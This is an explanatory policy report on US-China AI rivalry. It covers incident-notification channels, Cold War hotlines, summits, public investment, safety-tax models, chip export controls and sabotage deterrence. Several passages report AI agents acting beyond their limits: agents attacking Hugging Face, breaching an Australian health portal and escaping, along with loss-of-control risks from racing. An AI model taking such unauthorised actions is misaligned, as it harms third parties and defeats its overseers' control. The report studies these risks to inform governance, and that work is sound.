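A telephone line or message system is easier to set up than the arrangements it depends on. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to require its leading AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably want to assign technical staff. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

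**A duty to report.** Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. California requires AI developers to report incidents, and New York soon will, but the reports go to state officials, who would have to tell the federal government before anyone could warn China. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. That rule would cover a break-in but might not cover a model that misbehaved inside its developer's own network.

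A channel between rival governments should carry questions as well as notices. After the July attack on Hugging Face, four days passed between the company's disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington during those four days what was happening. Washington would not have known, but the question would still have been useful because the US government could have asked every American developer to check its logs.

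The two governments would need to agree on which AI incidents require notice. Triolo suggests that a government should give notice when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could bury serious warnings among trivial ones, while a high one could delay the first message until after the damage. To reduce both risks, technical staff could exchange routine notices and pass only the gravest incidents to senior officials. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that both countries' leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

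**Crisis lines need staff who can explain what happened.** The recipient of a warning will want to know whether the incident was really an accident. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. Washington replies that it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same, perhaps nine times in ten, so China's estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent. If Washington also sent logs that an attacker could convincingly fake only one time in five, the estimate should fall to about 7 per cent. A line between two political offices, with no engineers at either end, would therefore do little to calm a crisis.

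Logs shared to prove that an incident was an accident may also reveal how a company's systems work or where its defences are weak. The two governments could agree in advance on what to leave out and how the recipient may use the rest. Without such rules, officials will hesitate over what to send when speed matters most.

Even a good channel between Washington and Beijing would leave other countries out. VOA reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in 2026, and the September agreement would not require either country to warn Australia. Smaller states, the EU and the UK would need their own arrangements, probably starting with their allies.

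### What did the Cold War hotline and naval rules achieve?

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The hotline began as a pair of teleprinters because written messages gave both sides time to translate and think.

The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could check his message against what the aircraft did. A government that received an explanation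 of an AI incident would usually have less evidence to check it against.

The hotline did not change what either side wanted. President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years. A hotline is also useless if one side does not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had already suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It could also suspend an AI channel.

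In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required them to stay clear of each other, forbade simulated attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and required notice of dangerous exercises. Naval officers met every year to review the incidents.

By 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, was saying incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain some of the improvement, but the agreement survived the return of hostility in the 1980s. The agreement could not prevent deliberate confrontations, such as the one in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there.

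The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and it needed no inspectors because a captain could see at once when someone aimed a gun at his ship. Few rules for AI would be as easy to police. The closest may be a ban on rivals sending AI agents into each other's power grids. The victim could detect the intrusion, though it might take days to establish whose agent it was.

China and the United States already hold naval talks of this kind. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), officers from both militaries met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, around the time of the Shenzhen summit. They reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed an agenda for 2027. These officers would be better placed than trade officials to work out rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft.

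### What have summits, the UN and scientists changed?

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The institutions created around the summit have mattered more than the declaration. Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test advanced models, and the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which gave governments a common summary of the evidence.

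At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. The promise carried no penalties for breaking it, and some of the leading companies' policies let the companies relax their safeguards if competitors do. Later summits moved away from safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, and the hosts of the Delhi summit a year later put more emphasis on economic development.

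The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel of 40 experts, which is to report every year, and a Global Dialogue open to all governments. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can order a developer to do anything. Chatham House argues that the UN generally cannot override states on technology, that it lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up, and that its search for consensus tends to weaken agreements. The panel may still be useful to governments that have no testing institutes of their own, because it can give them an assessment that does not come from a developer or a rival power.

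Scientists can agree to more than diplomats can because their agreements don't bind their governments. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Chinese policy documents have since discussed loss of control over AI, though the scientists' meetings may not be the reason.

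Cold War experience suggests that unofficial meetings between rivals' scientists can help, but slowly. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences would make the arms race worse. Soviet and American scientists discussed the question at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. These discussions probably contributed to the treaty, along with the high cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work.

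### The case against talking

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder. McGuire still sees some value in dialogue as a way to understand the risks and build confidence. Stronger sceptics think talks can leave a country worse off.

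One worry about talks is that a government may postpone its own safety measures while it waits for an agreement, and a rival that is behind can use the time to catch up. The 28 months between the Geneva and New York talks produced little. But the latest diplomacy has not stopped Washington from putting pressure on China. It restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's own Treasury helped direct and write the rule. Domestic safety rules are at greater risk of delay, but a government can avoid this by not making them conditional on a deal. Waiting for a crisis before talking is also risky. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and Chatham House expects that durable AI governance may likewise emerge only after a crisis.

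Another objection is that a government can promise restraint without intending it. Even in the assurance game, a state that plans to race has a reason to make such a promise, because it does better if its rival holds back (3 instead of 2). A promise alone should therefore persuade nobody. Actions that would set back a government that planned to race are more convincing, and talks can establish which ones the other side would find reassuring. Sam Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told VOA that the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Abiri, the law professor who coined "Regulation Sacrifice", proposes in Caixin that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. If each government then imposed such duties on its own companies, the other could read the law and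 look for evidence of enforcement.

Talks also give each side a chance to spy. A government that explains how it tests models may show its rival how to get a dangerous model through the tests, and an incident report may reveal what a secret system can do. Such disclosures matter most in a close race, where learning a rival's position can lead both sides to take less care over safety. Governments can reduce the danger by discussing failures and precautions instead of capabilities. For example, one could warn the other that agents had escaped through a type of weakness without revealing the model or its performance.

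### Which talks suit which stakes?

An incident channel is worth having in all three stakes cases. If AI is an ordinary technology, the channel helps governments deal with accidents that cross borders. If a lead brings lasting power, each side will be quick to suspect an attack, so a credible explanation could prevent a war. If haste endangers everyone, the first warning of a disaster might come through the channel. It mostly requires a few technical staff and some care with secrets. Talks about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons are also worthwhile in every case, as is joint work on how AI errors could start a war. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios for such errors are still lacking.

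The case for sharing methods for testing models depends more on the stakes. Sharing is useful if AI is an ordinary technology and urgent if haste could cause a shared catastrophe. If a lead in AI brings lasting power, the leader will want to withhold any method that could also help its rival build better systems.

Talks aimed at a binding limit on the pace of development make sense mainly if racing could lead to a catastrophe for all sides. If AI is an ordinary technology, such a limit would do more harm than good. If a lead brings lasting power and haste adds little danger, the leader would have little reason to sign and the follower would be tempted to cheat. But methods for verifying compliance will take years to develop, so technical talks about them would need to start before governments know which of these situations they face.

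A bargain over how to divide the gains is needed only if a lead brings lasting power. A state that expects its rival to dominate it permanently has a strong reason to race, or even to attack first. The leader could weaken that reason by offering the follower access to its technology, as in the pact that Stafford and Trager describe, or by offering to guarantee the follower's security. It would have to make the offer while the follower could still threaten to catch up, because once the lead was decisive, the follower could not make the leader keep its word.

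## What does public investment buy?

A government can offer a rival a share in its technology only if that technology is worth sharing. Public money can help create such technology, but it can also pay for safety research, defences, or officials who understand AI. These investments affect a race differently.

| What the money buys | Example | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| More capable frontier models | The crash programme that a US commission recommended in 2024 | Speeds it up |
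| Computing power for researchers and firms | The EU's planned AI gigafactories | Depends on what they run |
| Wider use of AI | China's AI Plus policy and the US Genesis Mission | Small, unless the uses are military |
| Safety research | British government grants for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend | Makes a careful pace cheaper |
| Defences against misuse | Protecting power grids from AI-assisted hacking | Poses little threat to a rival |
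| Expertise inside the state | Officials who can test a model themselves | None directly, but better decisions |

### Promises and payments

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research. Most of the money goes to scientists who use AI, not to people building a more capable general model, so the comparisons its launch drew with the Manhattan Project are misleading. In July 2026 officials chose 278 projects, of which universities lead 168 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a $60 million effort to build and run nuclear facilities more cheaply and safely. Twelve second-phase awards worth $159 million in total followed in October, including one for a simulation of an experimental fusion device,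 according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

One part of the mission is closer to an arms race. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that the Pentagon and the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons will use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapons components, including nuclear ones. A foreign government is likely to pay more attention to this weapons work than to the fusion simulation.

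The sums announced for the Genesis Mission are far larger than the funding that is certain. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. It is unclear how much of the agencies' $5 billion is new money. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion in 2027 for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would instead allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Selected projects may still receive no money, because the department can cancel negotiations for any reason. The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in April that it was hard to define how much the mission would need,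 according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

Officials cite competition with China when they ask for this money. Yet the president's 2027 budget would cut the National Science Foundation, which has funded basic AI research for decades, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). That one-year cut would be almost as large as the agencies' total commitment to Genesis.

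The EU's gigafactories are large data centres where firms, universities and public bodies could rent computing power. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, offering up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets and expecting at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The planned public support was once twice as large, according to the Czech newspaper e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne. Česko zapojuje silné zbraně*.

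The EU would provide half of the €10 billion, but it has only €1 billion available. That is just enough for the first phase, which offers up to €100 million each for four medium-sized sites and €200 million each for three large ones. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that the other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–34, which governments have yet to agree. Public funds are supposed to cover 34 per cent of the cost, but this applies only to chips. If chips made up 60 per cent of a site's total cost, public funds would cover about 20 per cent of the total.

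Nobody has started building. An informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, but potential bidders now doubt they would find enough customers. The tender requires sites to divide their computing power equally between training models and running them. Fakti.bg, citing another outlet, reports that industry experts put demand at about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running. If total demand exactly filled a site of 100,000 chips, 20,000 of the 50,000 chips reserved for training would stand idle. The Commission has extended the deadline for the large sites to 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for the medium-sized ones are due in February, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*, which adds that Deutsche Telekom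 is still wary of the economics.

Private investment is far larger than public investment. Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence, at more than $53 billion, is about ten times what American agencies have committed to Genesis. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, reports that France announced around €110 billion of investment pledges for AI in February 2025, but finds that European public investment is still far smaller than the private plans in the United States. A few billion in public money will hardly change how fast the leading companies move. It can do more where companies have less reason to spend, such as on safety methods that their competitors could copy.

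### Should the state build superintelligence itself?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a much bigger programme than Genesis, like the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Supporters of such a programme expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage and think it naive to rely on Chinese restraint. They want a coalition of democracies to build it first and use its lead to protect itself.

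*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows how a government could choose to race even if it feared the technology. Suppose Washington believes that if it races, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. Suppose it also regards a Chinese superintelligence as equally bad, whether or not China keeps control of it. Racing is then the smaller risk. But if an agreement that Washington could verify cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer.

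Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and argue that anyone who believes this should be most afraid of a race. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack American data centres first, perhaps with hackers or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not see the programme, or thought they would win. If they did not understand, there would be no race to join. They would probably see the programme, because it would need so many chips and so much electricity. If they thought they would win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

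If foreign spies can steal the results, the rival keeps up, but security good enough to stop them gives the rival more reason to attack. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting. Rendall and colleagues, who take up their argument, think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

A lead in AI could be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it and so make a loss of control more likely. Anyone whose AI could defeat every foreign army could also use it against their own country's institutions, so a programme meant to protect democracy might end it. Answering to elected officials might make a public programme less dangerous, but it would have to work quickly and in secret, which would limit what those officials could oversee.

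Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. That threshold is very low, and it depends on the score of 0 for holding back alone. If a government thought that holding back alone would leave it subject to its rival, and scored that outcome at −10, it would need to be about 58 per cent sure.

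Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation is weakest on verification. They say a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but inspectors do not yet have a reliable way to tell what a data centre is computing. Without verification, Washington might still put China's chance at 20 per cent and decide to race. Their argument does show that a crash programme is a poor way to buy safety, but it does not rule out other spending. As they point out, the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

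### A joint international laboratory

Some researchers propose that rivals build advanced AI together. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Members of a joint laboratory would have less reason to race each other, because they would all share the results. They could also pool their safety researchers, who would otherwise duplicate each other's work in secret. Harack and colleagues consider pooling resources one of the few kinds of agreement that can already be verified.

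A government can see its partners put money and chips into a joint laboratory, but not what they are doing at home. A member could send its second-best scientists, learn what the others know and use it in a secret programme. The laboratory would also concentrate power in whoever ran it, and one successful theft could expose everyone's work. If the laboratory hurried, it could lose control of its AI as easily as a national programme could. A joint laboratory limited to safety research would avoid much of this, because its members would reveal less about their strongest systems and lose less if a partner cheated.

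### How can a subsidy make AI safer?

The "safety tax" is what a developer gives up, in capability or money, to make its AI safe. A company that uses a fifth of its chips for safety work has a fifth fewer for making its models more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how the price of computing power affects this choice:

1. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s).
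2. Its performance is p = B × X_p^β, where B is its productivity and β measures how much extra computing power helps.
3. Its safety is s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ), where A and α do the same job for safety.
4. Its chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance. Its chance of causing no disaster is s / (1 + s), and a disaster hurts everyone.

The parameter θ measures the size of the safety tax. When θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. When θ is 1, a 10 per cent gain in performance lowers safety by about 9 per cent unless the developer spends more on safety.

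For two identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1. If each developer has an 80 per cent chance of causing no disaster, the chance that neither causes one is 64 per cent. If both double their computing power and divide it as before, the chance of no disaster rises to 68 per cent when θ is 0.5 but falls to 59 per cent when θ is 1.5. In the full model, developers would also change how they divide it.

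A subsidy therefore speeds up a race dangerously when capability outgrows safety. If Washington and Beijing both subsidised computing power, the effect would resemble a lower price for everyone, and both countries' systems would become more dangerous if the safety tax were steep. Nobody knows how steep it is. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates. This suggests a mild tax, but the study offers little evidence about today's AI agents.

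A subsidy to one developer can work differently if it is so large that nobody else can compete. The favoured developer can then stop worrying about performance and put its cheap computing power into safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This assumes that the developer values greater capability only as a way to win. It also assumes that the rival's government does not respond with its own subsidy, though in a race between states it probably would.

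Smaller subsidies can backfire. When the safety tax is fairly steep, subsidizing the more productive developer is better, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap and tempts both to cut corners on safety. When the tax is very steep, giving no subsidy may be safest. Helping the more cautious developer isn't reliably safe either, since a less cautious rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers and don't claim to have proved them. Their model also assumes that the subsidy comes from a third party that cares only about safety, whereas a government in a race wants its own side to win.

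Public money is better spent on safety directly than on making all computing power cheaper, but even a safety subsidy may not increase total safety work. A developer that had planned to use ten units of computing power for safety could accept ten free units and move its own to performance. To prevent this, a government could require the developer's total safety effort to rise, or pay for research that any developer can use. In the model, a method that made capable systems easier to control would reduce θ, which a discount on chips cannot do. Sharing such a method with the rival could benefit both sides, because faster safety work makes a careful pace easier to sustain.

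### Who gains from talk of a race?

Many of the people who call for public support would receive it themselves. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of a race with China wins American AI companies government patronage, protects them from regulation and makes them seem too strategically important to fail. Opponents of a federal data protection law, 2022 antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill have cited this race. OpenAI has presented a broader right to train its models on copyrighted material as a matter of national security.

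In March 2024 a collection of essays from the AI Now Institute criticised the terms of public support, under which governments often carry most of the risk of a new industry while private investors take the profits. It also pointed to an American pilot scheme to give researchers computing power, for which companies donated some of the resources. Genesis relies on company donations too, and scientists who build their work around a donated model may have to pay for it later.

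The reply to this criticism is that companies do not always get what they want from a race. Chip export controls closed a large market to American firms and, as the AI Now Institute itself acknowledges, left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". If the criticism were right, we would also not expect the AI executives' call for a slowdown in September 2026. And a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so officials have to use other evidence to judge how close China is and how much that matters.

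A real rivalry can still lead to bad subsidies, so both sides of this dispute can be right. The criticism of subsidies is most persuasive where companies receive support and owe nothing in return. A government could ask for outside testing or more safety work in exchange, and publish the terms.

### What can a middle-sized state buy?

Computing power alone does not make a country independent. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that Europe's gigafactories would run on American chips. Britain had put close to $1.5 billion into computing by early 2024, and Microsoft pledged nearly twice as much for data centres there. In the AI Now Institute collection, Matt Davies described the planned British public supercomputer as a "fantasy of independence" that hid a deeper reliance on Silicon Valley. Nvidia, which coined the term "sovereign AI", gains when each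 country decides to build its own AI.

A country can reduce its dependence more cheaply by finding out where it is vulnerable. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) recommends mapping those weak points with help from industry, then using public purchasing, competition law and support for open models to create alternatives. Its examples include Vietnam, which combines a leading domestic company and research on local language models with foreign partnerships. According to Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), open models trail the best closed ones by five to 12 months. For a hospital or a tax office, being able to change supplier may matter more than that delay.

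Tran argues that when the great powers cannot verify each other's AI, middle-sized states with technical skill and ties to both, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, can gain influence by certifying systems and translating between different sets of rules. These states would have to pay for testers and laboratories, which cost far less than frontier models. But a certifier needs access to the systems it judges, and it could lose China's trust if the United States presses it to choose a side.

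### Spending in the three stakes cases

| Spending on | Ordinary technology | Lasting advantage | Shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Mostly duplicates private investment | Valuable, but may provoke an attack | Harmful |
| Computing power | Useful if there are customers | Helps if the state controls how it is used | Useful if reserved for safety work |
| Wider use of AI | Best value | Strengthens the economy but may not decide the race | Does little about the main danger |
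| Safety research | Prevents accidents | Helps the leader keep control of its own AI | Best value |
| Defences against misuse | Useful against criminals | Also useful against a stronger rival | Very valuable |
| State expertise | Useful | Useful | Useful |

If AI is an ordinary technology, Ding's research supports spending on education and adoption, so AI Plus and most of Genesis are sensible uses of money. Safety research and defences are still worth paying for, though perhaps on the scale of safety work in other industries.

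If a lead brings lasting power, small programmes achieve little, because a few hundred million dollars a year will not decide a contest in which single companies invest tens of billions. A programme large enough to decide it would be hard to hide. The leading country might get more from protecting its models against theft, which preserves its lead without speeding up development. A country that is behind, with no lead to protect, would need either a much larger programme or a share of the leader's technology.

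If rushing AI development endangers everyone, subsidies for frontier capability increase the danger, and safety funding helps most when the results reach every developer. Defences also help, because they protect a country against a rival's accidents as well as its own. Expertise is useful in all three cases, but a government that hires no specialists of its own until a crisis will have to rely on the companies to explain what went wrong.

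## Can a government slow a rival, or itself, without losing ground?

A country that leads in AI can protect its lead without going faster, either by denying chips to its rival or by making its own models harder to copy. If these measures work well enough, it may be able to slow its own developers and still stay ahead. How much it can slow them depends on the size of its lead.

### How far behind is China?

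The usual starting point for estimating America's lead over China is Epoch AI's average of seven months, based on models released up to December 2025. This probably understates the lead because Epoch compares release dates, and American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months for this reason. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

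The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, instead estimates the American lead from computing power. ChinaTalk reports that IFP estimates the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on past trends, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks China recovers about half of that lead by copying American models.

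| Estimate | Method | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Release dates of models with similar test scores | 7 months on average |
| ChinaTalk | Epoch's figure, plus an allowance for unreleased models | About 9 months |
| Amodei | His own judgement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| IFP, with copying | Computing power, less the gain from copying | About 6.5 months |
| IFP, without copying | Computing power alone | About 13 months |

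IFP's figure is close to Epoch's when it includes copying, but the evidence for it is thin. IFP had to rely on a few sources, such as experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, to estimate the gain from copying.

### What does a follower gain from the leader?

ChinaTalk calls the follower's advantage "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which focused on getting AI agents to write software. In September Anthropic reported another 151 million, which it linked to Alibaba, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). These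 are Anthropic's own counts of its competitors' attempts, and they don't measure how much those competitors gained.

A follower also saves money by waiting. Leading companies pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. The follower can also read published research, hear about promising methods through shared acquaintances, or steal the model itself.

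The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have started to hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now do so in under 1 per cent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and a grey market in China already resells access to its Claude models through accounts abroad. Hiding the reasoning also gives little protection in programming, where customers need to see the code. A copier can run that code, keep what works and train on it.

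Some people think Chinese companies keep up mainly by using their chips more efficiently. If so, slowing American companies would hardly slow Chinese ones. ChinaTalk doubts that explanation, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more ways to use chips efficiently. American companies also learn from the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish.

### American chip controls since 2022

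Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor Washington could control. Anthropic gains commercially when Chinese competitors fall behind, but chips are also central in IFP's figures. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months.

The United States has limited China's access to chips in stages, with several reversals:

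| Date | American measure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | A limit based on processing power, which caught both of those chips | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers drew on stockpiles and sought domestic suppliers |
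| April to August 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20, then sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, with a 25 per cent share for the US government | Chinese customs at first held up imports |
| November 2026 | Restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers | Beijing objected |

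The United States could not have restricted China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment on its own. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and the Netherlands and Japan added controls on other chipmaking equipment in 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would also have capped chip sales to most of the world's smaller states, but the Trump administration dropped it in May.

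The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Supporters of licensed sales want Chinese companies to keep depending on American chips, while opponents object to giving a rival more computing power. On IFP's figures, sales that doubled Chinese companies' computing power would gain them about three months. In November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

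When DeepSeek came close to the best American models at lower cost in January 2025, many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, reasoning that when training becomes cheaper, companies train better models instead of spending less, so the side with more chips still builds the better ones. The 16-fold gap in computing power is consistent with his view, but American companies also invest far more money, and nobody has separated the effect of that investment from the effect of the controls.

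Tighter controls on chips and distillation may have recently slowed Chinese AI progress. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, relays a Reuters report that they did so within weeks. Blocking distillation could plausibly work that quickly, but a chip shortage would normally take longer to affect finished models.

Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. The same column describes Chinese engineers carrying hard drives full of model software and training data through South-East Asian airports. It defends the old policy of allowing such rentals, because they kept Chinese money away from Chinese chip factories and gave American agencies a chance to watch what the engineers were doing. By closing this route, Washington will slow Chinese developers now but give them more reason to buy Chinese chips later.

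Beijing has also shown that it can retaliate. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, whose processing China dominates. After Trump and Xi met that month, Beijing suspended those controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to many more Chinese companies. Export controls are therefore partly a contest over which side can go longer without the other's goods.

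The US government can also withhold finished models. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Withdrawing a model from everyone keeps rivals from distilling it, but also hurts American customers. Banning only foreign users would hurt American customers less, but the resellers that ChinaTalk describes could help those users get around the ban. Anthropic already refuses to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate.

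### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the great powers will restrain each other through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with spying and covert hacking, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this. The paper argues that this situation largely exists already, and that governments should make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

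The prisoner's dilemma from the start of this subject shows how such a threat could work. In it, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose successful sabotage would leave the racing state with 1. If the rival has a one-in-three chance of succeeding, the expected value of racing alone falls to 3, the same as mutual restraint. With any higher chance, the threat turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better to hold back too.

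The main objection is that a government retaliating against a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, while a government sabotaging an AI project has to act beforehand, on a guess about how close the project is to success. If it acts too early, it attacks a rival that was no threat, and if it waits for proof, it may be too late. A software breakthrough might leave no visible sign, and developers could spread the work over many sites.

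It is also unclear whether sabotage would achieve enough. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a hacker who ruined a training run might set them back only days. Bombing would cause a longer delay, but it would be an act of war against a state with nuclear weapons. A government threatened with bombing might doubt that its rival would take that risk, in which case the threat would not deter it. If it did believe the threat, fear could lead it to attack, as Mueller warns. Governments can treat sabotage as a serious danger in a close race without adopting it as a policy.

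### Proposals to slow the leader

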